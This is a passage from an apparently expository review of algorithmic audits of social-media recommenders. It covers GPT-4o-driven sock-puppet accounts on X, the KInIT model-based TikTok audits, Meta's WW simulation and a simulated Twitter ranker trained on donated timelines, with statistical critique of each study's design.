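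The prompt also required the model to act on at least one in every five posts, rather than ignore them all, so that X would have enough behaviour to learn from. But each post went to GPT-4o in a separate call with no record of earlier ones, so the model couldn't tell how many posts it had just ignored. An account that acted on a random fifth of posts would have a 33% chance of ignoring all of any given five consecutive posts. In practice, the accounts acted on 63% of posts, so they rarely ignored five in a row.

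| Action | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Read the replies | 139,000 | 57.1% |
| Ignore | 90,151 | 37.1% |
| Like | 14,095 | 5.8% |
| Follow the author | 13 | under 0.01% |

An account that opens the replies to more than half of the posts it sees and almost never follows anybody is unusual. The time it spends on each post is also artificial, because it depends on how long GPT-4o takes to answer. The model repeats every post before reacting, so all the personas probably spent longer on long posts, whatever their interests.

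### What the algorithmic feed added

To compare the two feeds, Morosini and colleagues calculated an amplification ratio for each type of content. They took its share of each account's feed each day, averaged over days and then over accounts, and compared the results:

amplification = (share of For You / share of Following − 1) × 100%

Political posts made up 38.0% of the Following feed and were amplified by 14.2% in the For You feed, which implies a share of about 43.4% there. The table gives 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

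| Content | Share of Following | All accounts | Left-leaning personas | Right-leaning personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 38.0% | +14.2% (9.1 to 19.8) | +18.1% (13.1 to 24.5) | +8.7% (2.1 to 17.8) |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23.3% (15.8 to 31.9) | +22.3% (11.5 to 34.2) | +24.5% (16.2 to 37.2) |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6.1% (−14.6 to 2.1) | −1.4% (−10.9 to 8.9) | −17.0% (−28.5 to −5.5) |
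| Toxic | 3.9% | +39.2% (14.4 to 69.7) | +80.3% (50.4 to 109.7) | −4.0% (−16.7 to 12.0) |
| Polarising | 14.0% | +32.3% (23.7 to 41.6) | +36.9% (26.6 to 46.6) | +25.8% (14.7 to 43.1) |
| Authors with many followers | 64.5% | +3.4% (−6.1 to 16.7) | −11.0% (−12.8 to −9.0) | +38.4% (30.3 to 46.8) |

The For You feed showed more right-leaning content to both groups, which suggests that X was not simply giving people more of what they agreed with. Toxic posts had the highest ratio, but they were rare to begin with, so the increase was about 1.5 posts per hundred, compared with 5.4 for political posts.

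For You includes posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, so the ratio reflects both X's choice of candidate posts and its ranking of them. X also influenced the baseline, the Following feed, because the synthetic accounts chose whom to follow from its suggestions. That feed had more than twice as much right-leaning as left-leaning content, even though most of the personas leaned left. If X's suggestions favoured the right, the ratio would understate the platform's total influence.

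GPT-4o's unusual behaviour could also have shaped the For You feed. A left-leaning persona that keeps opening the replies to offensive posts may cause X to show more of them, whereas a real progressive might have scrolled past. But on the accounts' first day, amplification was already 37.9% for toxic posts, 29.8% for right-leaning ones and 48.4% for polarising ones. These figures are all close to or above those for the whole period, so weeks of unusual behaviour can't be the main reason for the overall result. The researchers did not publish first-day figures for each political group, so the gap between left-leaning and right-leaning personas on toxic posts is less certain.

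The intervals in the last two columns are probably also too narrow. Morosini and colleagues estimated them by repeatedly resampling the personas. Personas are the right unit to resample, but six or eight are too few for the method to work well.

### Changing age, gender or location

Morosini and colleagues also tested whether X treats people differently because of who they appear to be. Within each persona, they randomly assigned accounts to four conditions: a baseline, a different location, a different age and a different gender. The IP address indicated location, and the declared birth date indicated age. Only the display name indicated gender, so changing it could have an effect only if X infers gender from names. The prompt stayed the same in all four conditions, so a persona described to GPT-4o as a 35-year-old man still behaved as one when the profile gave the age as 70.

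They call the resulting difference the policy-conditional signal response, which is the Δ(s₁, s₀) defined earlier. Most comparisons of user types change the behaviour as well as the signal. In the vaccine example, changing only the declared age from 20 to 60 reduced the number of antivaccine videos per hundred from 12 to 8. If an account aged 60 that prefers gardening receives 5, an auditor who compares it with the account aged 20 finds a gap of 7, of which 4 comes from the declared age and 3 from the behaviour:

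12 − 5 = (12 − 8) + (8 − 5)

The researchers measured the outcome as "lift", the share of a type of content in For You minus its share in Following. They preferred a difference to a ratio because many accounts saw no toxic posts in Following on a given day, and a ratio would require dividing by zero. But a response that shifts both feeds equally cancels out of the lift. If X suggested more conservative accounts to older users, and both of their feeds moved to the right by the same amount, the estimated effect of age would be zero.

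Three signals and six outcomes gave 18 effects, each averaged over all personas, and two were statistically significant. An older declared age raised the lift of toxic posts by 0.80 percentage points (0.02 to 1.58), and a location in a more urban state lowered the lift of polarising posts by 1.60 points (−2.97 to −0.23). Neither effect was significant after correction for the number of tests, and about one in 18 would be significant by chance. The other 16 results don't rule out sizeable effects. For example, the interval for the effect of a male name on political content runs from −1.45 to 3.25 points, while the total lift of political content was about 5.4 points.

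Of the 252 effects estimated for individual personas (14 personas × 3 conditions × 6 outcomes), 26 were significant at the 5% level, compared with about 13 expected by chance. If the tests were independent, an excess that large would have a probability of less than one in a thousand. They aren't independent, because the three conditions share a baseline group and several outcomes overlap, so the researchers rely on a joint test for each outcome. For each of the six outcomes, this test rejected the hypothesis that all 42 effects were zero, with p-values from below 0.001 for left-leaning content to 0.022 for polarising content. With only about 15 accounts per cell, such tests can reject a true hypothesis slightly too often, which makes the weaker results less convincing.

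The personas also received different changes. One moved from Arizona to Texas and another from Florida to Colorado; some became older and others younger. Some of the variation may therefore come from the particular states and ages rather than the personas. The persona that moved within California can serve as a check. The proxies matched only the state, so X probably detected no change, and the effects of location on this persona should be close to zero.

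### Whether the model's biases cancel

GPT-4o doesn't behave exactly like the people it imitates. Morosini and colleagues argue that this matters little when comparing signals, because both accounts in a comparison use the same model and its biases cancel. In their discussion of limitations, they add the crucial restriction that this applies only to "additive" bias.

Let s be 0 for one declared age and 1 for the other, and let q measure how far the model's behaviour departs from a real user's, with 0 meaning no departure. A simple equation for the outcome is:

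Y = a + b·s + c·q + d·s·q

Here b is the platform's response to age for a real user, c is the effect of the odd behaviour on its own, and d says how much the odd behaviour changes the response to age. Subtracting the outcome at s = 0 from the outcome at s = 1 gives:

(a + b + c·q + d·q) − (a + c·q) = b + d·q

The term c·q cancels, as Morosini and colleagues say, but d·q remains. The comparison gives the right answer for real users only if d is zero or the model behaves just like them. Suppose a = 8, b = 2, c = 10 and q = 0.4, with outcomes in antivaccine videos per hundred:

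| Account | Outcome at s = 0 | Outcome at s = 1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real user | 8 | 10 | 2 |
| Model, d = 0 | 12 | 14 | 2 |
| Model, d = 5 | 12 | 16 | 4 |
| Model, d = −5 | 12 | 12 | 0 |

With d = 5, the audit's estimate is twice the true effect, and with d = −5, the estimate is zero. If d were below −5, the estimate would have the wrong sign.

There are good reasons to doubt that d is zero on X. A recommender with little data on a user's behaviour may rely on age and location, then give them less weight as it collects more. Accounts that act on 63% of posts supply a lot of this data, so X may have relied on their profiles less than it would for a person who mostly scrolls. Morosini and colleagues mention that there could also be a bias in the other direction, because all their accounts were new and X may weight profile signals differently for established users.

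Their main finding, that X's response to age, gender and location depends on the persona, is a further reason for doubt, because in their design the persona is the behaviour policy. If X responds differently to a signal when the behaviour is a simulated progressive's rather than a simulated conservative's, its response may also differ between a simulated progressive and a real one. The differences in the states and ages assigned to each persona could instead explain the finding, but stronger evidence for persona-dependent effects would weaken the case that the model's biases cancel.

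The experiment is still valid because the assignment was random. A genuine difference between two groups of accounts with the same persona shows that X responded to the signal, at least for accounts that behave as these did. Morosini and colleagues say that their framework needs only a fixed policy and behaviour realistic enough to trigger personalisation. That is enough to detect unequal treatment, but not to estimate how much real users are affected or to conclude from a null result that they are treated equally. The cancellation argument also doesn't hold when the auditor compares different personas, such as when measuring the gap in toxic content between left-leaning and right-leaning ones, because GPT-4o may imitate one political group better than another.

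An auditor can estimate d by running the same matched accounts with different behaviour, for instance with two language models or with and without the instruction to act every five posts. In the example with d = 5, the difference between ages is 4 at q = 0.4 and would be 3 at q = 0.2. If the difference changes linearly with q, it is 2 for a real user. This method requires data on real users to measure q, and many more accounts. With a standard deviation of 6 between identical accounts and 20 accounts in each of the four groups, the standard error of the change from 4 to 3 would be 6 × √(4/20), or about 2.7. Even without measuring q, an auditor who gets similar results from several quite different policies has better grounds for applying those results to people.

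Models newer than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, probably misread fewer posts, but they would still open too many replies if the prompt pushed them to act and gave them no memory.

### Agents trained on two viewers

In *PersonaAct*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on real viewing behaviour before deploying it. They recorded two people watching 1,719 short videos, interviewed them with an automated system and wrote a persona for each. They then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model that can process images, to predict from a video's frames and audio how long each person would watch. For the first viewer, training nearly halved the model's error, but removing the persona from the trained model made almost no difference.

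On new accounts on Bilibili, a Chinese video platform, the number of content categories in each run of 50 videos fell by 20% over 800 videos for the first simulated viewer and by 40% for the second. The researchers also tested how easily a feed changes when a user's preferences change. An agent watched 400 videos as usual and 400 more with its preferences reversed, so that a video it would have watched for longer than 90% of others now got a watch time near the bottom tenth. They measured how much the feed changed by comparing the mix of categories in the two phases using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 if the mixes are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common.

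| Platform | First viewer | Second viewer |
|---|---|---|
| Bilibili | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Kuaishou | 0.27 | 0.24 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that Bilibili's feed is the easiest to escape. The evidence for this ranking is weak, since it comes from two simulated viewers and the paper gives no uncertainty intervals. The scores would also be above zero if the feeds had not changed, because two samples from the same feed differ by chance. The ten most common categories made up only half of the first viewer's Bilibili feed, so there were probably dozens of categories in all. With 100 categories, two samples of 400 videos from an unchanging feed would score about 0.09 on average, close to the 0.11 on Douyin. An account that kept its original habits for all 800 videos would show how much of each score comes from chance and from the platform's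 ordinary turnover.

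## Generating scenarios from a model of users and content

A language model can generate a synthetic user's response to each video, but the auditor still has to decide which users to simulate, which interests to give them and how to convey those interests to the platform. *Model-based Algorithmic Auditing of Social Media AI Algorithms*, a 2025 position paper by Ivan Srba and four colleagues, proposes using a statistical model for part of this work. This "social media model" is a simplified, aggregated description of users, content and the interactions between them, with the same categories for every platform. Auditors would query it when designing a test and could also use it to help predict a bot's next action. Srba and colleagues expect that reducing manual work could let audits represent users better, compare platforms and run repeatedly over long periods.

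KInIT developed the idea between August 2024 and June 2026 in the AI-Auditology project, which Srba led. The resulting software has run two audits of TikTok. But the model behind it contains much less than the proposal described, and researchers still made most of the choices about what the audits covered.

### From a question to a report

The auditor starts with a question, such as the earlier one about antivaccine videos and age groups. The question is turned into an abstract scenario, which describes the users and their actions without naming any accounts or videos. At this stage, the auditor can query the model for details such as a platform's age distribution or how many videos a typical user likes. The abstract scenario is then translated into a script for a particular platform. Bots run the script and record what the platform recommends. A language model annotates the recorded items,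 and the auditor compares the groups in a report.

Abstract scenarios are the main novelty. KInIT's *D3.1 Audit scenario co-creation methods* (2026) explains that they define a population, for instance 100 users of whom 56% are female, rather than listing accounts as a conventional script does. They also contain search phrases and general actions such as "up-vote" in place of preselected videos or creators, so the bots find whatever is available when the audit runs.

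The auditor enters all this in a web form called the Study Designer. The auditor chooses the platforms, countries, topics and age groups, then either sets a total number of accounts for the software to divide among them or fixes the number in each small group. The form offers only countries where KInIT has proxy servers. It can also load an earlier study as a template, which would help with repeating an audit.

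KInIT says that a researcher can turn a question into an abstract scenario in a few minutes, which would be much faster than writing a new program. That estimate covers only the design. Someone also has to write the search phrases, describe each topic to the language model and register the accounts.

### One scenario on two platforms

The software supports TikTok and YouTube Shorts, YouTube's feed of short videos. An example scenario has a user aged 18 to 24 in the United States who believes that the earth is flat. The account has to watch 25 videos that support this belief, pause for a day, and then watch recommended videos for an hour a day for 15 days. Both of KInIT's audits with the system used TikTok, so the last column of the table is only an illustration.

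| Abstract scenario | TikTok | YouTube Shorts |
|---|---|---|
| User aged 18 to 24 in the US | TikTok account with a suitable birth date and an American proxy | Google account with a suitable birth date and an American proxy |
| Believes that the earth is flat | Search for phrases such as "proof earth is flat" and watch matching videos | Run the same searches and watch matching Shorts |
| Watches recommendations | Open the For You feed | Open the Shorts feed |
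| Likes a video | Press the heart | Press the thumbs-up |
| Bookmarks a video | Add it to favourites | Save it to a playlist |

Translation is only partly automatic. A researcher has to help register each account because platforms may require email or phone confirmation or a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep bots out. Each account then keeps the same proxy address for the whole study.

The software stores the bot's instructions as a list of steps, with conditions and loops. In the seeding phase, for instance, the bot picks a search phrase at random and passes the first 51 results to the predictor that determines each action. It watches, likes and bookmarks the matching videos, and repeats this with other phrases until it has seen 25. Each step calls a separate tool that performs the action on the platform. If TikTok moves the like button, engineers have to repair the tool, but they don't have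 to change the scenario.

The search phrases are harder to transfer. For the TikTok audit, the researchers wrote some simple phrases and had GPT-4.1 suggest more. They then checked each one by hand because TikTok blocks some searches, which was common for climate change. An auditor would have to repeat the check on YouTube, where the same phrase could return very different videos. Some phrases, such as "global vaccination efforts 2025", will also go out of date.

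Actions may not carry over exactly either. A like or a saved video may count for more on one platform than on the other, so synthetic users following identical instructions can send signals of different strength. If flat-earth videos came to dominate the TikTok feed but not the YouTube one, the cause could be the recommender, the seeding videos or the weight each platform gives to a saved video. An auditor could narrow this down by also running synthetic users with a harmless interest, such as cooking, on both platforms. If cooking videos came to dominate both feeds equally fast, weaker signals on YouTube would be a less likely explanation.

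### What the model contains

The model has two layers. The domain layer lists the categories that all platforms share, such as age groups, genders, regions and types of behaviour. The platform layer assigns numbers to those categories in a separate configuration file for each platform. The table shows some of KInIT's example settings for TikTok.

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Users aged 18–24 and 25–34 | 25% and 30% |
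| Female and male users | 55% and 45% |
| Users in Asia-Pacific and Western Europe | 28.62% and 9.89% |
| Preferred content in Asia-Pacific | Music and dance, entertainment |
| Share of videos that users aged 18–24 interact with | 0.15 |
| Average daily use in Asia-Pacific | 62 minutes |
| Standard deviation of daily use | 10 minutes |
| Average viewing time per video | 21 seconds |
| Average sessions per day | 12 |
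| Random factor for the amount of viewing | 0.5 to 1.5 |

After drawing a user's age group, gender and region, the software looks up behaviour that depends on them. Region determines the preferred content and the average daily use, while age determines the engagement rate, which is the share of videos the user interacts with. The software draws the user's actual daily time from a normal distribution around the regional average and calculates roughly how often the user interacts:

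interactions per day ≈ engagement rate × (daily time / viewing time per video) × random factor

A 20-year-old in Asia-Pacific who spends the average 62 minutes would see about 177 videos and interact with about 27 of them. With the random factor, the number of interactions would range from about 13 to 40. Other researchers can reproduce the same population of users by giving the software's random generator the same starting number.

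This model of behaviour is very simple. Gender has no effect, and age affects only the engagement rate, so a man of 20 and a woman of 60 in the same region have the same preferred content and expected daily time. Drawing 1,000 users instead of 100 therefore adds mostly random variation and few new kinds of behaviour.

The model also contains little information about content. It was supposed to include distributions of harmful content, such as topics and fact-checked false claims, but the preferences in the example are broad genres. An auditor can't use them to find out which kinds of user watch flat-earth videos, or which false claims about vaccines are common enough to test.

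### The data TikTok did not provide

The model is so simple partly because KInIT could not get the data it wanted. KInIT's *When Research APIs Close the Door* describes its attempts to get access to TikTok's Research API, which lets approved researchers request data from the platform. KInIT first applied on 19 December 2023. TikTok rejected two applications, then admitted in July 2025 that it had assessed the institute's eligibility incorrectly.

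The approval was for the Virtual Compute Environment, a more limited service that KInIT had not asked for, and the login details didn't work. TikTok's support team then said that KInIT had access to the Research API. When that didn't work either, the team said that non-profit organisations other than universities could have only the Virtual Compute Environment. KInIT got working access on 30 September 2025, 21 months after its first application and nine months before the project ended.

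Access to the Research API would not have solved the whole problem. In *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) compared what users see on TikTok's and Meta's platforms with what researchers can retrieve through the companies' research interfaces. They found that the platforms' filters leave the research data incomplete and structurally biased. To learn how behaviour depends on age, gender and interests, researchers would also need records of which videos each user watched, liked and skipped.

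KInIT looked for other sources, including research papers, platform reports and a public opinion survey with 3,326 respondents in the Czech Republic and 2,370 in Slovakia. Marketing blogs had the most information. The TikTok figures came from DataGlobeHub, Backlinko and Zebracat, and the YouTube figures from DataGlobeHub, Hootsuite and Passport-photo.online. These sources were too varied to collect the numbers automatically, so the researchers extracted them semi-automatically and put them in the configuration files. None of the model's distributions were learned from records of individual behaviour.

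KInIT describes the figures as "contextual priors and calibration points", meaning rough starting values. They are good enough for setting the length of a daily session, but much less suitable for claiming that a population represents TikTok's users. Giving Western Europe's share as 9.89% suggests more precision than such sources can support.

| | Proposal | Built by June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Population and user types on each platform | Separate distributions of age, gender and region |
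| Content | Topics and fact-checked false claims | Mainly broad genres by region |
| Interactions | Frequency of each action, overall or for a type of user | Engagement by age, time by region and platform-wide averages |
| Sources | Research, surveys, fact-checks and platform data | Mainly marketing sites |
| Audits | Repeated over time, on several platforms and in several languages | Two audits of TikTok |

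### The TikTok drift audit

The smaller of the two audits, *The DSA's Blind Spot*, examined advertising to minors. The larger, *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, by Branislav Pecher and colleagues at KInIT, examined gradual changes in the mix of videos in a user's feed. It used 68 accounts, half male and half female, all with American proxies and a declared age of 18 to 24. Each account supported or opposed one of four topics: flat earth, vaccines, climate change or US politics. In US politics, "support" meant right-leaning and "oppose" meant left-leaning.

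| Group | Accounts | Videos watched to build the interest | Videos liked in the feed | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral and polarising | 32 | 25 on cooking, then 25 on the topic, and another 25 on the topic after three days | Cooking and the account's side of the topic | 15 days, starting in September 2025 |
| Polarising only | 32 | 25 on the topic | Cooking and the account's side of the topic | 15 days, starting in September 2025 |
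| Mixed polarity | 4 | 25 from each side of US politics | Both sides of US politics | 9 days in January 2026 |

Pecher and colleagues divided each daily hour into two halves and counted the videos of each kind in every half-hour. Let P be the number of videos on the polarising topic, C the number on cooking and U the number of unrelated ones. Let S and O be the numbers of topic videos that support and oppose. The three measures can then be written as:

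preference measure = (P + C) / (P + C + U)

topic measure = (P − C) / (P + C)

stance measure = (S − O) / (S + O)

The first measure is the share of the feed that matches the account's interests. The second is 1 if all the matching videos are on the polarising topic and −1 if they are all on cooking, so 30 political videos and 10 cooking videos give 0.5. The third compares the two sides in the same way. Drift is the change in a measure over the course of the audit.

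#### Cooking took over most feeds

In the group that started with both interests, the share of matching videos quickly rose to about 70%, but almost all of these were about cooking. Watching another 25 videos on the polarising topic after three days made hardly any difference.

The accounts that started with only a polarising topic had more varied results. The paper gives two sets of counts for the topic videos, one in the main text and one in an appendix that appears to cover the same 32 accounts.

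| Topic | Topic videos, main text | Topic videos, appendix | Cooking videos, appendix | Unrelated videos, appendix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat earth | 735 | 472 | 2,675 | 6,822 |
| Vaccines | 126 | 121 | 510 | 9,372 |
| Climate change | 6 | 3 | 1,202 | 3,894 |
| US politics | 5,117 | 3,010 | 714 | 3,953 |

The appendix may count a video only once when several accounts saw it, which would explain the lower numbers. Either way, the shares differ widely between topics. In the appendix, political videos made up 39% of the feeds of accounts interested in US politics. For accounts interested in the other topics, the shares were 5% for flat-earth videos, 1% for vaccine videos and less than 0.1% for climate videos. The political share stayed fairly stable after the first day, apart from two short periods of mostly unrelated videos. Cooking videos overtook flat-earth videos after about five days.

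Pecher and colleagues call the shift towards cooking a neutralising effect and see signs that TikTok suppresses topics associated with misinformation. The accounts' own behaviour could also explain the shift, because every account in these two groups liked and bookmarked every cooking video. If a feed contains ten cooking videos and one vaccine video, the account sends at least ten times as many positive signals about cooking as about vaccines. A recommender that treated all topics alike would then probably show even more cooking.

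Popularity is another possible explanation. Pecher and colleagues compared TikTok's totals for ten common hashtags on each topic. Cooking had 177.6 million, US politics 31.1 million, vaccines 22.3 million, climate change 1.2 million and flat earth 0.6 million. They point out that politics and vaccines are similarly popular but got very different results. Flat earth is even stronger evidence that popularity isn't the only cause, because it had the lowest total but produced more topic videos than vaccines did. However, hashtag totals accumulate over years, and many vaccine videos probably date from the pandemic. The feed depends on how many suitable videos TikTok had available in September 2025.

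To measure how much of the effect came from the likes, the researchers could add another group of accounts that skipped cooking videos. They could also give some accounts a harmless niche interest, such as beekeeping, and have them like cooking videos too. If cooking videos displaced beekeeping as quickly as they displaced misinformation, the researchers would have little reason to think that TikTok was singling out misinformation.

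#### Mostly the account's own side

For US politics, accounts on either side in the second group mostly received videos from their own side, and the balance did not drift. Accounts that favoured flat-earth claims also received mainly videos that agreed with them. The accounts that opposed vaccines got an average of only two vaccine videos in 15 days. That is reassuring, but the result comes from four accounts and does not cover users who reach such videos through searches or links.

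The mixed-polarity accounts liked videos from both political sides, but their feeds leaned heavily left from the start, and the later drift was small by comparison. The stance measure moved from about −0.7 to about −0.8, which means the left-leaning share of the political videos rose from about 85% to 90%.

Pecher and colleagues report a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻²² for this preference, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. A test that compared one number per side for each of the four accounts could not give a p-value below about 0.03, so the reported test must treat many observations from the same four feeds as independent. The four accounts show a large imbalance, but they can't show whether TikTok favoured the left. As the researchers acknowledge, events in the United States may have led people to post or watch more left-leaning videos that month. To separate the effect of those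 events from any preference by TikTok, they would need to know the mix of political videos available at the time.

### How much broader the scenarios were

KInIT's *AI Auditology D.1.2 Final report* (2026) says that the two audits validated the method, and that designing scenarios with the model made user populations more representative and behaviour more authentic than in earlier studies with manually defined scenarios.

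The drift audit only partly supports this. Its 17 kinds of account were a mixed group and the 16 combinations of four topics, two stances and two ways of building an interest. Mosnar and colleagues also had 17 scenarios when they repeated the older TikTok audit by hand. The drift audit was better in other respects, because it ran four accounts of each kind, followed them for up to 15 days and recognised videos by their content instead of their hashtags. But these improvements came from the language model and the automation, and an auditor could have made them without a statistical model of TikTok's users.

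The population was not sampled from that model either. With the example configuration, about 17 of 68 randomly drawn users would have been aged 18 to 24, and most would have lived outside the United States. KInIT says the model informed the choice of age groups and the distribution of accounts, but a person still decided to use one age group and one country.

The accounts also behaved differently from the users in the model. Each account in the audit had one long session, whose length KInIT based on the average daily time on TikTok, 59 minutes. In the example configuration, users spread their time over 12 sessions a day. Accounts in the audit's first group liked about 70% of the videos they saw, while users aged 18 to 24 in the example configuration interact with 15%.

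The topics were also narrower than their names suggest. All 40 search phrases for US politics, 20 for each side, mention Donald Trump. The accounts initially simulated people with strong views on one politician, so the results may not apply to users who follow Congress, local elections or housing policy. A model with detailed data on political interests could have generated such users, but KInIT's model lacked that data.

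There are good reasons for the narrow design. The audit was small, so it followed KInIT's advice to use a grid, and keeping age and country the same made the topics easier to compare. But an audit this narrow can't also be evidence that the model broadens coverage. Testing that would require running a hand-designed population and a model-generated one of the same size at the same time, on the same question, and checking whether the model-generated accounts revealed problems that the hand-designed ones missed.

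KInIT calls its model a prototype and plans to add data as it becomes available. It hopes to get this data mainly through Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, which lets approved researchers request data from very large platforms. The detailed rules for these requests came into force on 29 October 2025, too late to affect most of the project. Pecher and colleagues want to run larger audits over longer periods and on several platforms, and to test other combinations of watching, liking and bookmarking. KInIT has also prepared funding proposals for work on elections, online radicalisation and climate disinformation.

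The most useful addition would be data on combinations of attributes and behaviour, such as how often users in their sixties who watch vaccine videos also like them. With these data, the model could generate types of user that a researcher would not have thought of. More marketing statistics on age or daily use would make the existing averages more accurate, but the auditor would still have to come up with the users' interests.

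## Simulated platforms built from code or behavioural data

To rehearse an audit, an auditor needs a simulated platform that takes in an account's behaviour and returns a feed. KInIT's model can't be used for this because it describes TikTok's users but doesn't rank videos.

The main benefit of rehearsing an audit on a simulated platform is that the auditor knows the right answer. If an audit of the live TikTok finds no effect of age, nobody outside the company can tell whether it missed one. In a simulation, the auditor can build in the effect from the earlier example, four more antivaccine videos per hundred at age 20 than at age 60, and run the planned audit a thousand times. With four accounts per age group and a standard deviation of 6 between identical accounts, fewer than one run in five would detect the difference. The auditor can also remove the effect and count how often the audit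 still reports one. A formula gives the same answers in a case this simple, but no simple formula exists when each click changes the rest of the feed.

Researchers use "platform model" for three different things:

| | Company's code with simulated users | Ranker trained on behavioural data | Estimate of a hidden recommender |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it does | Runs the real software on test accounts | Predicts what users will engage with and ranks posts accordingly | Checks which of several candidate recommenders best explains what users did |
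| What is known | The code | The posts, and how some real users reacted to them | What users did |
| What is guessed | How users behave and, usually, what they post | The platform's ranking rule, and how other users would react | What the platform showed, and how users choose |
| Who can build it | The company | Outsiders with donated data | Outsiders with records of user activity |

### Facebook's code with simulated users

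In *WES*, Ahlgren, Berezin and colleagues (2020) describe WW, a system they built at Facebook. WES stands for web-enabled simulation, which means running simulated users on a platform's real software. WW uses the same hundreds of millions of lines of code as Facebook and simulates only the users.

Each bot controls a test account. A script sets up the community, such as the size of the friendship network and any groups that spread fake news. At each step, the software advances a virtual clock, one bot acts and a monitor records what happens. The bots call Facebook's back-end code directly instead of tapping on a screen. A layer called the mechanism controls what the bots can see and do, and helps keep them away from real users. Engineers can test a new rule by changing the mechanism, without rewriting the platform.

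One use of a simulated platform is to find ways to hinder scammers. A scammer bot learns by trial and error, with a reward for finding suitable victims, while the simulated victims follow simple rules. Engineers then search for platform settings that make the scammer fail but barely affect ordinary users. One option is to hide likely victims from scammers, which would work even if Facebook couldn't identify the scammers.

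Ahlgren and colleagues distinguish platform realism, the degree to which a simulation uses the real platform, from end-user realism, the degree to which its bots behave like people. WW has high platform realism by design but doesn't always need end-user realism. Bots that regularly sent each other messages were enough to catch some faults in Messenger. An audit of recommendations usually needs more end-user realism, because the feed depends on what the account does.

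A later study at the company, now called Meta, found that test accounts with a history catch more software faults. *Enhancing Testing at Meta with Rich-State Simulated Populations* (Alshahwan, Blasi and colleagues, 2024) compared empty test accounts with accounts that had already posted, commented and exchanged messages in WW. Across five versions of Facebook, Messenger and Instagram, automated tests using the accounts with a history ran 38% more of the code and found 115% more faults on average. The study looked for bugs rather than harmful recommendations, but its result supports letting sock puppets build up a history before measurements start.

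Meta also uses WW to run a "Test Universe", a private copy of its social networks with 82,177 test users. By August 2023, more than 21,000 employees had taken over one of these accounts to try out features by hand. All the posts are synthetic, so a test user registered as a 15-year-old won't see videos promoting eating disorders unless somebody has added them. An auditor could add such videos and check whether the software shows them to a 15-year-old less often than to an adult. The test couldn't show how many of these videos real teenagers see, since that depends on what real people post and watch.

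WW can also run read-only bots on real data, but these bots can't like or share anything, so they can't build up the history that personalisation depends on.

Only Meta can run any of this, although the auditors it hires under Article 37 of the Digital Services Act could ask for access. Other outsiders have to build their own.

### A ranker trained on donated timelines

*Auditing the audits* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2024) used a simulated version of Twitter to find out how much an audit's results depend on its design. The simulation learned users' tastes from donated data, whereas the toy model behind the amplification paradox used invented tastes. Volunteers installed a browser add-on called Horus, which recorded the tweets they saw and how they reacted. Between October 2022 and January 2024, 739 active users donated more than 16.7 million impressions (tweets displayed on their screens).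 They liked 91,129 of these tweets, or about one in 180, and retweeted 20,724.

The researchers trained two models on these records, one to predict likes and one to predict retweets. Each model is a set of small decision trees, and each tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. The most useful inputs included the tweet's age, its average word length, and how similar its author was to the authors whose tweets the user had last liked or retweeted.

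The models' average precision was 86.3% for likes and 77.6% for retweets. This measure reaches 100% if a model ranks every tweet that users liked above every tweet they didn't. It depends on how common likes are in the test data, so it doesn't show how well the model would rank an ordinary timeline, where likes are rare. Compared with a naive baseline, the models reduced cross-entropy, a measure of error that penalises confident wrong predictions, by 55.9% for likes and 45.1% for retweets.

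The researchers then simulated timelines for 6,363 real French accounts that tweeted about politics. They collected tweets from 95,778 of the accounts these users followed, which covered about two-thirds of each user's friends on average. (In this study, "friends" are the accounts a user follows.) Each simulated user logged in once a day for 15 days in March 2023. The software gathered the tweets that the user's friends had posted or retweeted in the previous 18 hours and gave each one a score:

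score = P(like) + P(retweet)

It produced two feeds from the same tweets, one sorted by score and one with the newest first. The user read between 5 and 100 tweets from the top. The researchers drew this number from 256,000 sessions recorded by the add-on, in which the median was 30 tweets.

### How many friends, and how much scrolling

Sock-puppet auditors have to decide how many accounts a puppet follows and how many posts it reads. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti varied both and compared the median age of the tweets in the two feeds.

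| Design | Chronological feed, minutes | Ranked feed, minutes | Gap, minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 100 friends | 166 | 287 | 121 |
| Realistic numbers of friends | 47 | 271 | 224 |
| 10 tweets per session | 25 | 269 | 244 |
| 50 tweets per session | 67 | 271 | 204 |

An audit whose puppets have few friends would find only about half of the difference between the two feeds that realistic accounts experience, mostly because feeds drawn from a small pool of tweets must overlap. If a puppet's friends posted 40 tweets in the past 18 hours and it reads 30 of them in each feed, the feeds must share at least 20 tweets, whatever the algorithm does. If its friends posted 1,000, the feeds need not share any. According to one sentence in the paper's results, puppets with few friends may overestimate the difference, but the paper's figures and discussion both support the opposite conclusion.

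The number of accounts that bots follow is a problem for earlier audits. Bartley and colleagues' Twitter bots followed between 55 and 59 accounts, whereas three-quarters of Twitter users follow more than 150 and a third follow more than a thousand.

Short sessions have the opposite effect, because the ranked and chronological feeds differ most at the top. The researchers measured the variety of authors by perplexity, which is 4 for a feed that shows four authors equally often. Perplexity was 40.0% lower in the ranked feed in sessions of 10 tweets, and 29.8% lower with realistic session lengths. Bandy and Diakopoulos used sessions of 50 tweets, which were longer than most real ones. On the simulated platform, using 50-tweet sessions made a fairly small difference to how strongly a few authors dominated the feed.

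An audit with few friends and short sessions therefore contains two errors that partly offset each other. Before creating any accounts, an auditor can use the simulation to estimate the net error, which nobody could work out from the live results alone.

### Grouping users by their own politics

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also tested the finding from Twitter's own experiment that the ranked timeline favoured the political right. Like Morosini and colleagues, they compared the ranked feed with the chronological one, but they counted impressions instead of shares of the feed.

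Across all simulated users, right-wing members of the French parliament again did better than left-wing ones. Tweets from far-right members appeared 69.6% more often in the ranked feed than in the chronological one.

The researchers then estimated each user's politics from the members of parliament the user followed, and calculated amplification separately for each group of users. Within these groups, the ranked feed mostly favoured the users' own side. Far-left users saw 42.2% more tweets from Communist members and 30.8% fewer from members of LREM, Emmanuel Macron's centrist party.

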